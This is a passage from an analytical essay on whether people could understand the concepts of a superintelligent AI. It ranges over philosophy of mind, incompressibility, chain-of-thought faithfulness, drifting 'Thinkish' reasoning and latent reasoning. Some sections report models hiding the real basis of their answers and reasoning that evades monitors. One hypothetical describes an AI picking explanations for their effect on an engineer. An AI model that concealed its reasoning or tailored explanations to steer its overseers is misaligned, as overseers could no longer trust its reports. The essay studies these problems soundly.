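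Wentworth thinks this is probably true, mainly because of evolution. If a type of concept were natural in our world, it would be strange for human brains not to have evolved to use it, or for people to have spent so long trying to describe their thoughts without finding a way to talk about it. The evolutionary argument seems plausible for concepts that help with hunting or raising children, but weaker for concepts that didn't affect survival, which probably include many that an AI would find in physics. Wentworth also allows that a major change in the world, such as AI taking it over, could make new types of concept natural.

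It is also unclear what would count as a new type. English speakers can make a noun out of almost anything. "Wave function" is a noun, but the concept doesn't work much like the concept of a dog. Until someone defines the types mathematically, having a noun for something is poor evidence that people were already equipped to think about it.

### Teaching nuclear physics to someone from 1600

Nobody in 1600 knew any nuclear physics. Suppose a modern physicist tries to teach it to an able 20-year-old from that year. The student knows arithmetic, some geometry and the ancient idea of the atom, a word that comes from the Greek for "indivisible".

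Some of the lessons are quick. To explain radioactive decay, the teacher gives the student 1,000 coins to toss and removes every coin that lands heads. About 500 coins remain after one round, 250 after two and 125 after three. A coin that has survived ten rounds is no more likely to land heads in the next round than a coin that has survived one. Radioactive nuclei decay in the same way, and their half-life corresponds to one round.

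Chain reactions aren't much harder. One nucleus splits and causes two more to split, which cause four more, and so on. A kilogram of uranium-235 has about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei, so about 80 doublings are enough to split them all. A student who knows the story about doubling grains of wheat on a chessboard will see why this is alarming.

The energy is harder to explain. When a uranium nucleus splits, the pieces have about a thousandth less mass than the nucleus had. If a whole kilogram splits, about 0.9 grams disappears, and Einstein's equation E = mc² gives the energy released as 0.0009 × (3 × 10⁸)², or about 8 × 10¹³ joules. The student can do the multiplication on the first day but has no concept of energy, so the answer means nothing to them. To acquire that concept, the student has to learn much of mechanics and the theory of heat. Understanding what holds the nucleus together also takes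 calculus, probability and quantum theory, none of which existed in 1600.

Even so, the student could probably learn it. Babies born in 1600 were almost certainly as capable as babies born now, who know even less than the student but may be studying nuclear physics 20 years later. An adult would find it harder. Deutsch told Patel that prehistoric or pre-Enlightenment people would have to learn much more than a modern language to understand quantum computers, including many of the habits of thought that go with that language.

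Good notation would help people learn the AI's new concepts faster. *On the Existence of Powerful Natural Languages* argues that specialised notations are powerful because they have earlier discoveries built into them. It quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who thought that probably nothing in the modern world would have astonished a Greek mathematician more than ordinary people doing long division. Before Arabic numerals, division took serious mathematical ability. Notation can therefore turn a task at the limit of human ability into schoolwork without any change in the brain, and people are probably poor judges of where that limit is.

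Someone in 1600 who said that humans could never understand the inside of the atom would have been wrong, which is a reason to be wary of such claims now. But the example is weak evidence for universality, because human minds produced nuclear physics, so it had to be something they could understand. Any list of concepts that people eventually mastered leaves out any that they never could, and the AI's concepts haven't been selected in this way.

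### The limit of tens of steps

A commenter on the post about general intelligence objected that the conscious mind is flexible but can reliably follow a program for only tens of steps. If so, it may not matter much that people could compute anything in principle. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 50 steps without a mistake about 60% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts.

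Writing the steps down and having a colleague check them improves these numbers a great deal. If the colleague catches 99% of the mistakes, only one step in 10,000 will contain an error that survives, and the pair will complete 1,000 steps correctly about 90% of the time. Real checkers often miss the same mistakes as the people they check, so the gain would be smaller. Chunking also helps. A mathematician can divide a 900-step proof into 30 smaller results of 30 steps each, then use each result as a single step in a final argument, so nobody has to follow more than 30 steps at a time.

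In the debate under *AI risk*, EHeller similarly argued that a person can understand *Moby-Dick* without being able to recite it. The_Duck replied that some useful concepts might take 100,000 pages of English to write down, with no shorter version possible, and that each page might make sense only to someone who had most of the others in mind. A reader could keep such a concept on paper but couldn't hold all the pages in mind at once. A thousand people could learn 100 pages each and perhaps build something that worked, but none of them would understand the concept.

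So the objection still applies to concepts that can't be broken into parts small enough for humans to understand, if there are any. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that the physicist Mario Krenn expects computers, probably soon, to produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand. He also thinks new tools, possibly AI systems themselves, could help break these solutions into manageable chunks.

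This can work only if human-sized chunks exist. The success of human science suggests that much of the world does divide up this way, although scientists with small working memories could hardly have discovered the parts that don't. An AI that can keep 10,000 things in mind at once doesn't need such chunks for its own work, so even where they exist, it might have to do a lot of extra research to find them.

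## The argument that some concepts will stay out of reach

Sceptics about universality expect some of what an AI knows to be permanently beyond human understanding, but they disagree about why. People might lack a necessary mental faculty, or the AI might sort the world into different categories than people do. Some of its knowledge might have no explanation short enough for people to follow, or might be of a kind that words can't convey. Some of these obstacles would matter only if the AI were very far ahead of people, while others already exist between humans.

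### Faculties that humans may lack

The philosopher McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, presumably could never be taught what an electron is, even though electrons are real and monkeys are partly made of them.

McGinn also imagines a mind that works the way the philosopher David Hume thought human minds do, with every idea a copy of something the mind has perceived. It could have the concepts of ice and water but not of an atom, because it has never perceived one. It might wonder why ice melts, but it would never understand why. McGinn doesn't think human minds are this limited. But they must work on some principles, and he sees no reason to assume that those principles let people solve every problem they can pose. Deutsch's charge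 of supernaturalism doesn't apply, since electrons are natural even though monkeys can't think about them.

McGinn's example of a closed problem is how the brain produces consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain is responsible. But introspection reveals only conscious experiences, not how they depend on the brain, and he argues that studying the brain from outside won't reveal this dependence either. He admits that the long failure to solve the problem only suggests that humans can't solve it.

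Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses finding a theory intuitive with being able to state it and use it correctly. People can do the second without the first. In quantum mechanics, for instance, a particle can be in a superposition of two locations. Perhaps nobody will ever be able to picture this, but physicists can write down the equations and predict what the particle will do. McGinn's evidence is mostly about bafflement, so at best it shows that people would never find the true theory of consciousness intuitive.

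If having a concept means being able to use it, then physicists have the concept of superposition, however strange they find it. An AI might likewise give people many theories they could use but that never felt intelligible. This limit is much milder than the monkey's, since a monkey can neither understand electrons nor calculate with them. Vlerick and Boudry claim only that McGinn's argument fails, not that human minds can grasp every concept.

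The linguist Noam Chomsky makes a more general argument from biology. Since the 1970s he has distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. The genes that enable people to grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) expects that whatever gives people some mental capacities likewise rules out others. His example is a rat in a maze that depends on prime numbers. Suppose the way out is to turn right at every prime-numbered junction and left at the others. A rat might memorise the turns at the first 12 junctions, but it would never work out which way to turn at junction 13.

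Chomsky also replies directly to Deutsch's view that human knowledge can grow without bound. He argues that something infinite can still leave things out, just as the infinite set of English sentences includes no Greek ones.

The maze suggests a better test for closure than whether people are baffled. If people were closed to one of an AI's concepts, they could memorise every example it showed them but wouldn't get better at judging new cases, however long they practised. Even that result wouldn't be conclusive, because the AI might have taught the concept badly.

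The obvious objection to the comparison with rats is that rats have no language, so nobody can explain prime numbers to them. Language and writing may let a mind get past the faculties it was born with. Chomsky himself notes that people can't navigate as ants and bees do but can sometimes match them with instruments. He would presumably answer that language is also a biological capacity with its own limits. Studying other animals can't settle this, because none of them has a language like ours.

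A weak superintelligence that is more than a fast human mind might have a concept that people cannot grasp. Ants are far less intelligent than people but find their way better, so a mind doesn't need to be much more intelligent overall to have a faculty that humans lack. An AI that learned mainly from human writing seems less likely to have many such faculties, because most of what it learned had already passed through human minds. Such faculties would be much less surprising in a strong superintelligence.

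### Ants giving instructions to humans

It is hard to give an example of a concept that no human could have, because a human has to write the example. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* avoids this problem with imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. The ants have somehow got the humans to do what ants want, as ants understand it.

In one memoir, the humans do only tasks for which the ants have concepts, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They never study disease, so when an infection spreads through the colonies, the humans don't know what to do. In another, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they farm anteaters on a huge scale and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and the humans can't explain it to them afterwards because the ants can't form the concept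 of an anteater farm.

The memoir most relevant to explanation describes humans who are free to study anything but may help the ants only by telling them things. The humans eventually become quite good at telling the ants where food and predators are, although some ants know where a predator is and still can't escape it. They can't explain infectious disease at all, and a fungus kills the ants. In another memoir, the humans are allowed to act, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, which helps for a while. But they aren't allowed to use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

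In these stories, communication works only where ant and human concepts overlap. Similarly, an AI could give people clear advice about where to drill for water but be unable to tell them why it wanted a certain factory closed.

The stories are better at illustrating the harm closure would cause than at showing that closure exists. Conitzer stipulates that the ants can't understand disease. The ants also have no language in which a patient human could define "fungus" using simpler words, and a believer in universality will say that this is how they differ from us.

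The ant analogy is meant for strong superintelligence. Conitzer also considers a more modest scenario, which is roughly weak superintelligence. In it, the AI understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one subject after a lifetime of study, or as well as a few generations of people could by working together. With a lot of effort and help, people could still contribute usefully to decisions, so they would not be in the ants' position.

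But Conitzer doubts that AI would stop there. Humans evolved recently, so it would be odd if they were already close to the best minds possible. Conitzer finds it more plausible that language and culture will keep extending what people can understand, but sees no reason to be confident that people will eventually understand everything important. As evidence of a limit, Conitzer notes that physicists have made little progress in a century towards an intuitive understanding of quantum physics. Vlerick and Boudry's distinction applies here too, since physicists have made enormous progress in using quantum physics.

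### A mind that never uses human categories

An AI might have trouble explaining itself even to people with all the mental abilities they need to understand it, because its ontology, the basic things and categories it uses to model the world, might be unlike theirs. Wentworth gives the simplified example of an AI that predicts everything by calculating how quantum fields change. The AI's model contains people, because some patterns in the fields are people, but it never uses the category "person" in its calculations. Similarly, it could predict that a rusty bridge will collapse by calculating the fields forward in time, without using the category "rust".

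A natural reply is that an AI that talks to people must be able to translate its concepts into theirs. A physicist who knows relativity can answer a school question about a rolling ball without mentioning relativity. The AI could likewise build a human-style model of the bridge whenever someone asked about it, so people would never need to learn about the fields.

Wentworth answers that the AI could talk without doing this. It could calculate what would happen after each sound its loudspeaker might make, then make the sounds that led to the result it wanted. It could pass an exam in the same way, by predicting which answers the examiner would mark as correct, without considering what the questions mean. Wentworth was playing devil's advocate and didn't think this was the most likely outcome. Still, the answer shows that fluent conversation doesn't prove that a mind uses the concepts its words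 express.

Suppose an engineer asks this AI why the bridge will collapse, and it replies that the bolts have rusted. The answer may well be true and may teach the engineer something, but it isn't how the AI knew, and the AI chose it for its effect on the engineer. Another participant in the discussion thought the problem would stay hidden as long as people were there to correct the AI. Once the AI had to judge for itself what people would accept, it would rely on an internal stand-in for human acceptance, which might match what people actually accept only in the cases they had checked.

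No conventional computer could run the toy model. A full quantum description of n particles, each with two possible states, generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any real AI must therefore summarise, and if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, its summaries will tend to resemble human ones.

A sceptic can make the weaker claim that there are several good ways to summarise the same thing. For example, a weather program may store temperature and pressure at a million points, have no item for "cold front", and still forecast well. People can usually find the cold front in its output, but they might not be able to name every pattern that makes its forecasts good.

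This obstacle depends more on how an AI learned than on how far it surpasses humans, and even a weather program that isn't superintelligent could present it. A weak superintelligence that learned from human writing would probably share most human categories, while one that learned only from raw measurements could differ much more. Learning from human writing is less reassuring for a strong superintelligence, because it would have had more opportunity to replace human categories with better ones.

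### Facts with no short explanation

Chess players can sometimes use a simple idea in place of a lot of calculation. Suppose the enemy king is chasing a lone pawn as it advances to the far end of the board. Players imagine a square whose side is the pawn's remaining path. If the king can step into the square on its next move, it normally catches the pawn. Someone can learn this rule in a minute and then judge hundreds of positions at a glance.

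For many other endings, nobody has found such a rule. Programmers can still solve them with endgame databases, called tablebases, which cover positions with only a few pieces. To build one, a program starts with every position in which Black is already checkmated. It then finds every position from which White can checkmate in one move, then every position in which all of Black's moves lead to one of those, and so on backwards. The finished table gives the fastest forced win from every winning position, although the program uses no concept of strategy.

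By 2014 the longest known win of this kind took 549 moves, with queen and pawn against rook, bishop and knight. A team at Lomonosov Moscow State University found it. The chess writer Tim Krabbé thought the positions after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 moves all seemed equally far from a win. If anything, Black looked better off after 400 moves than after 200. Krabbé wrote that a grandmaster would understand a shorter record win, of 262 moves, no better than a beginner would.

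The sceptic suggests that some truths have no short explanation. Some strings of data provably have no description shorter than themselves. There are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings: the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. If each shorter string can describe only one longer string, at least one of the eight has no shorter description. Mathematicians call such a string incompressible.

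Most longer strings are not much easier to shorten. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 binary digits but only 2,047 possible descriptions of ten digits or fewer, so at most about one string in 500 can have a description half its own length or less. The string 01010101010101010101 can be described as "01" ten times, but 01101000110111001010 looks like a record of coin tosses and may have no description shorter than itself.

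Tablebases are compressible in this strict sense. The one behind the 262-move win took up 93 gigabytes, but a short program containing the rules of chess and the backwards search would reproduce it. Anyone who understands that program knows in general why every win in the table is a win, but still can't tell who is winning in a given position without an enormous calculation. A chess idea has to be quick to use as well as short, and a tablebase may contain wins that no such idea covers.

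*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) applies the counting proof to AI decisions and concludes that advanced AI will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. One of its examples is an AI that uses a hundred facts about a person to decide whether to give them a loan. The AI could explain its decision by naming the two most important facts, but this would leave out the other 98, which also affected the decision.

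Suppose the applicant's income adds 6 points and their savings add 5, while each of the other 98 facts takes away 0.15 points. The total is 11 − 14.7 = −3.7, and the AI refuses the loan. Anyone who heard only about the income and savings would have expected it to approve the loan. "Many small things counted against you" is short and true, but it wouldn't help a bank clerk decide the next case. The exact explanation is the list of all hundred weights, and for a large neural network the equivalent list has billions of entries and is just a copy of the network. Yampolskiy adds that an AI could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but it would then sometimes have to make a worse decision.

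Doctors and engineers don't meet Yampolskiy's standard of complete accuracy when they explain their decisions, but their explanations are still useful. The counting proof shows only that some strings have no short description, not that an AI's decisions are among them. An AI that does well on cases it has never seen must have found some regularity in the cases it learned from, so its knowledge isn't like a record of coin tosses.

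Another, simpler reply is that brute facts are not concepts for any mind, so an AI that consults a tablebase has no concept to explain. Asking it for one would be like asking why the billionth digit of pi is what it is. Manheim adds that exhaustive search stops working when there are too many possibilities, as in designing a virus. An AI that succeeded there would need something better than a table, and people might be able to learn it.

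This reply seems right about tablebases, but it leaves out cases in between. A rule for predicting which drugs are toxic might involve 10,000 interacting conditions. It would be far shorter than a list of every drug and would work on new ones, so an AI that could apply it all at once would have a concept. For a person who can keep only a few conditions in mind, it would be hardly better than a table. Such cases are probably the sceptic's best examples, if they exist and nobody can break them into smaller ideas.

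Brute facts, which have no further explanation, limit every mind. Finding them doesn't require superintelligence, since programmers were publishing baffling chess wins by 1991. Between brute facts and the concepts humans can learn are concepts that depend on how much an AI can take into account at once. A weak superintelligence with ordinary reasoning and a very large working memory could have some of these concepts, and a strong one could have many more.

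Yampolskiy goes further and thinks advanced concepts could be very hard to explain even to slightly less intelligent listeners. Good teachers do this every day, which is evidence against his claim. He also proposes that concepts requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone, because nobody has scored that high. But an IQ score compares a person with other people, so it is unclear what it would mean for a concept to require one.

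### Knowledge that words do not carry

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1950s and 1960s that people know more than they can tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face from a thousand others but can't say how they do it. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge.

Riding a bicycle was another of Polanyi's examples. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. In a simple model, the curve needed to stay balanced has a radius of r = v² / (g tan θ), where v is the speed, θ is the angle of lean and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 19 metres at a speed of 4 metres per second and about 75 metres at 8 metres per second. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and memorising it would not enable someone to ride.

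Tacit knowledge can also make a speaker's explanations unreliable. Yampolskiy cites experiments on split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. These patients often make up reasons for what they have just done. An AI that recognised a disease without knowing how might also give a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with how it recognised the disease.

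Tacit knowledge is hard to explain in words, but people can still acquire it through practice and correction, as they do when they learn to ride a bicycle. This limit on explanation already exists between humans, so it applies to weak superintelligence as much as to strong. An AI that recognises tumours better than any doctor might have to teach mostly by showing doctors thousands of scans. That could work as long as the doctors can see the relevant details. They could not learn a pattern spread over 10,000 genes this way until someone found a way to display it.

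In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a case that seems to show that some knowledge cannot be put into words. Mary is a scientist who has lived all her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. It seems that she learns what red looks like, and that no book could have taught her this.

The philosopher David Lewis replied that Mary gains abilities, such as being able to imagine, remember and recognise red, rather than learning a new fact. In this view she is a bit like the new cyclist. Lewis agrees with Jackson that her books were not enough, so his reply doesn't support the idea that words can convey everything. But if he is right, an AI could still tell people all the facts, though those who lacked its experiences would be missing some abilities.

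McGinn says that a person born blind cannot grasp the concept of an experience of red, and that nobody can conceive of what a bat experiences when it navigates by echoes. This limit has little to do with the other mind's intelligence, since it applies even to bats. It would apply to any AI that had experiences unlike human ones, though nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences. It also wouldn't prevent humans from understanding most science, since a blind physicist can learn everything in an optics textbook, including the wavelength of red light. Conitzer considers the reverse possibility, that an AI could know all of neuroscience and still not know what it is like to be human, like Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who knows all the physical facts about color vision but has never seen color.

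### Plans that people would not recognise as good

People can also fail to understand what an AI proposes just because they don't know certain facts. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people can't keep all of its possible strategies in mind. On the board, a strong chess program is uncontainable for a beginner, although the beginner knows that it won't reach out and knock the pieces over. Strong cognitive uncontainability also requires that the agent know facts that people don't, and use them to make plans that people wouldn't recognise as good even if they saw the plans in advance.

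Yudkowsky's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to bring in cold water from a river and run it over nearby surfaces. But if they saw a drawing of an air conditioner, they wouldn't recognize it as a better solution, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work.

Yudkowsky stipulates that nobody explains the drawing, but an explanation would help a great deal. A medieval reader might well know that a wet cloth wrapped around a jar keeps the water inside cool. This works because a liquid takes in heat as it evaporates. An air conditioner lets a liquid evaporate indoors, then squeezes the vapour until it turns back into a liquid outdoors and gives up the heat. The reader could probably understand this in an afternoon, although the electric motor would take longer to explain.

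So strong uncontainability is compatible with universality. It limits what people can foresee or recognise on their own, and it can end once someone teaches them the missing facts. It is also the limit most likely to apply to weak superintelligence, because the AI only has to know something useful that people don't. Yudkowsky notes that even an agent less capable than humans overall can surprise them if it looks for solutions where they have trouble looking. A strong superintelligence would surprise people more often, and the missing facts might take much longer than an afternoon to teach. The medieval reader could also ask someone to switch the machine on. The room would get cooler, so the reader would know that the design worked long before understanding why.

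## Whether AI systems think in human language and can put their concepts into words

The hopeful argument depends on the AI thinking in something close to natural language, and today's leading AI systems seem likely to. They are language models, which learned mainly by predicting human text, and they often write out a lot of reasoning before they answer. But a model also does a lot of calculation between one word and the next that isn't in English.

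### What a model does between words

A language model adds one token (a word or part of a word) to the text in each pass. It first looks up each token's embedding, a list of several thousand numbers learned in training. A stack of layers then adjusts each token's list based on earlier tokens in the text. The model uses the last token's list to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text, which becomes the input for the next pass.

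A model normally has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row. Later passes can look up values computed in earlier ones, but each layer can use only what lower layers produced. If the top layer works something out, the model has to write it down before the lower layers can use it in a later pass.

A language model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer. The essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* compares this text to scratch paper. Writing down an early result makes it available for the next step, as in long multiplication.

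So a model reasons partly in words, which carry results from one pass to the next, while the work inside each pass happens in numbers. The words carry far less information than the numbers. Mistral 7B, a small open model, uses 4,096 numbers for each token, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 conveys at most 15 bits, less than 1/4,000 as much. This comparison exaggerates the loss, since many of the 65,536 bits are probably redundant or irrelevant to the answer. Still, the gap is large enough that a concept could affect which word the model picks without ever appearing as a word itself.

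### How much a model can do without writing

Gould and Ward (2026), in *Think Fast*, had models answer more than 30,000 questions with no written reasoning, then estimated how long a person would need for the tasks that each model got right half the time. That time has doubled roughly every year for six years, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 it was just over three minutes.

They also estimated how much reasoning an older model, o3-mini, had to write to solve the same tasks. For the tasks at GPT-5.5's limit, it needed more than 1,500 tokens, which is about 1,100 English words or four to five minutes of reading. GPT-5.5 may have solved these tasks by a different route, and they were all tasks that o3-mini could solve in writing. But for problems of this kind, it seems that a few pages of text can replace the silent reasoning, far short of the NAND-gate scale.

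AI systems are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same in mathematics. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story about AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests solved problems that would take about 6 minutes.

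Gould and Ward's three-minute figure covers many subjects besides mathematics, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. But a nearly sevenfold jump within one series of tests suggests that models need to write down less and less of their reasoning. This weakens the first step of the hopeful argument, that hard thinking happens in the text a model writes.

### Whether the written reasoning matches the computation

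A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Researchers cannot check this directly, because the reasoning consists of billions of arithmetic operations that they can only partly interpret, so they use indirect tests. In one, they add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B because of the hint but its chain of thought gives some other reason, the chain is unfaithful.

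Unfaithful chains are common, but estimates of how common vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning models that used a hint revealed this in only 1 to 20% of cases. It also cites Young (2026), who tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%. How a model was trained affected its faithfulness more than its size did. In another experiment cited in the paper, models rewarded only for correct answers became 10 to 14 points less faithful, while their accuracy stayed the same.

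In a second kind of test, researchers corrupt a step in the chain and check whether the answer changes. In one such study, steps stopped affecting the answer about 70 to 85% of the way through, though the later steps still looked like reasoning. A longer chain is not necessarily more faithful, since *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues found unfaithful chains tended to be longer.

The leading systems are hard to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI, which report some, test and report faithfulness differently. OpenAI found that Astra's chains of thought tend to be shorter and less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently because Astra has less need to put its reasoning into words. Most of the difference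 disappears when Astra writes at length, and its faithfulness had improved in a few tests.

The reasons that models leave out in the hint tests can be easy to put into English. The model could easily have written, "I chose B because the professor did." The tests are evidence about what the model's text contains, but they provide little evidence about k, the number of English words that each item of thought needs. They do count against simply reading a model's chain of thought to learn its concepts, because a model that can leave out a professor's opinion can also leave out a concept that nobody has thought to look for.

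A model could still write a separate explanation for people, as a chess player annotates a game afterwards. But it would need access to its own reasons, and a model that gives the wrong reason for choosing B may lack that access.

### Reasoning text that drifts from ordinary English

Even a faithful chain of thought is useful to people only if they can read it. In September 2025, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research published reasoning by OpenAI's o3 model that included the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". People online have started calling this dialect Thinkish. Readers have worked out some of its vocabulary. For example, "watchers" apparently means human overseers and "fudge" means sabotage. "Illusions" seems to mean different things in different places, and no one has worked out what some combinations of words mean.

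*On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* explains the drift by comparing it with the history of English. Speakers shorten and mumble words and give old words new meanings. Most people today can't read Alfred the Great's English, but the change took a thousand years because each generation had to understand its parents and children. A chain of thought has no listener who must understand it, so if training rewards only the final answer, a private abbreviation that helps the model is as good as a clear sentence, and may be better if it uses fewer tokens.

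This explanation is plausible, but the drift isn't inevitable. According to the same essay, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 became progressively more legible than o3, which suggests OpenAI deliberately corrected the problem. DeepSeek's models sometimes switch to Chinese partway through a proof, while the chains of thought of Anthropic's and Google's models were still mostly plain English.

Researchers don't agree on how to measure legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several definitions, including whether a person can follow the text and whether a weaker model can use it to catch bad answers. It also points out that a chain of reasoning can skip a crucial step that only a strong model could fill in, even when every sentence makes sense. Mathematicians complain about this in each other's papers, where a step introduced with "clearly" can take a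 day to work out.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) cuts off a model's solution to a word problem before the end and asks a reader to predict the final answer. The reader can be another model or the model that wrote the text. For example, if the text so far says that a baker made 36 muffins in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, a reader who understands it should predict 54. If only the writer could predict the answer, the text would have become a private language.

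Drift makes a translation longer, but so far perhaps not by much. A short glossary is enough for the words that readers have worked out, and a reader needs to learn it only once. The skipped steps could add much more length. A proof with ten missing steps may need ten extra pages, and the reader may not realise that anything is missing.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

Some models can reason without producing words at all. This is called latent reasoning. An ordinary model ends a pass by turning its final list of numbers into a token, and the next pass starts from that token's embedding. A latent reasoning model skips the token and feeds the list itself back in. In the notation of *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026),

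e_{t+1} = g(h_t),

where h_t is the list at the end of step t (the "latent thought"), e_{t+1} is the input to the next step, and g either leaves the list unchanged or adjusts it in a way the model has learned. After a set number of these steps, the model goes back to writing words. The advantage is that nothing has to fit through the 15-bit channel. The disadvantage for people is that they have nothing to read.

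Two well-known systems of this kind learn their latent thoughts from written ones, so those thoughts begin as a kind of shorthand for English. COCONUT starts with ordinary chains of thought and replaces them piece by piece with latent steps. CODI trains a model to compress written reasoning into a few lists of numbers.

Researchers have had some success in turning the shorthand back into text. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) used three kinds of probe and concluded that the lists of numbers encode meaningful reasoning steps. The simplest way to read them is to find the token nearest to each latent thought, but *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) says this recovers only fragments. It uses a separate decoder to turn latent thoughts into written steps. On about half of the questions, the decoded text contained every intermediate result of the reference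 solution in the right order, a better result than any of the compared methods achieved.

The same work then changed a question so that one intermediate value would differ. The decoded text usually showed the new value, and the final answer followed the decoded reasoning far more often than with the other methods. This is good evidence that the text described what the model was doing.

So latent reasoning can sometimes be translated into human language. But a full match on half of the questions is a modest result when people had already written down the solutions. A decoder trained on human solutions has no obvious way to express an idea that appears in none of them. It would probably substitute the nearest familiar idea, and its output would still read well.

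It is unclear how far leading commercial models have moved in this direction. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets it go over a problem repeatedly before it produces an answer. In a design like this, the text goes through some of the same layers several times in one pass. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the longest chain of calculation in Astra and other current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That piece introduces a Chinese translation of *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). Raschka doesn't think looping explains Astra's shorter chains of thought, and thinks a better explanation is that stronger models make fewer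 mistakes and need to write out fewer steps.

If Raschka is right, some of the loss of readable reasoning comes from models becoming more capable, so changing their design wouldn't restore that part. People also stop writing out their steps once they get good at something.

### Language and thought in people

Humans may not think in natural language either. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson argued in *Nature* in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication and that thought doesn't depend on it. Part of the evidence comes from brain scans. Reading or hearing sentences activates a network of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes, but working with numbers, understanding actions and judging what other people believe don't activate it.

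Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, accept the brain-scan evidence but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. They argue that a skill can shape the rest of people's thinking even if it becomes separate in the brain once they are expert at it. Deaf children who grow up without a sign language have trouble with some spatial reasoning and with working out what others believe. Some people who lose language after a stroke find it hard to see that cherries and bricks are similar in colour. Healthy adults learn rules less well when an experimenter interferes with their use of language.

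Lupyan and colleagues' best example is number. Hardly anyone could invent a system of exact number words alone, but children easily learn one along with the rest of their language. People without number words struggle to keep track of exact quantities, even if everyone around them can count. In this view, a vocabulary stores thousands of useful abstractions that earlier speakers discovered, and any sufficiently powerful learner can acquire them by learning the language. Lupyan and colleagues think this is why training on text has worked so well for AI.

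The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because language could supply a concept that people later use without words. For example, someone who learned to count in English can see that there are three cups on a table without saying "three". Lupyan had already argued that thought lacks the neat structure of sentences. In one wordless task, participants had to sort examples by who was acting and who was acted on, and about 40% failed to find the rule in time.

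If thought is largely wordless, people explain wordless thoughts to each other all the time, so an AI doesn't need to think in English to explain itself in English. This answers one of the sceptic's easier objections to the hopeful argument. But the case made by Lupyan and colleagues covers only abstractions that are already in the language. It gives good reason to expect that a model trained on text will share the concept of seventeen, but not that English will have words for whatever the model discovers afterwards.

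### Training a new word and asking what it means

If a model has a concept with no English name, people could give it one. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, proposes coining neologisms (new words) for machine concepts. In reply to a critic who thinks existing words are enough, the paper concedes that any concept may have a description in ordinary language, "albeit a potentially long and cumbersome one". But without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. They would also lose "houseboat" and "courthouse", which are easy to form only because "house" is short.

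A new word can also stop people from assuming that they understand a concept. OpenAI researchers found a part of a network that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would rather give such a part a new name, as a reminder that the machine's version of sentiment probably differs from the human one. They add that a new word lets people refer to a concept before they understand it. This is useful, but the word could easily be mistaken for an explanation.

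Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, turned the proposal into an experiment with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. It worked as follows:

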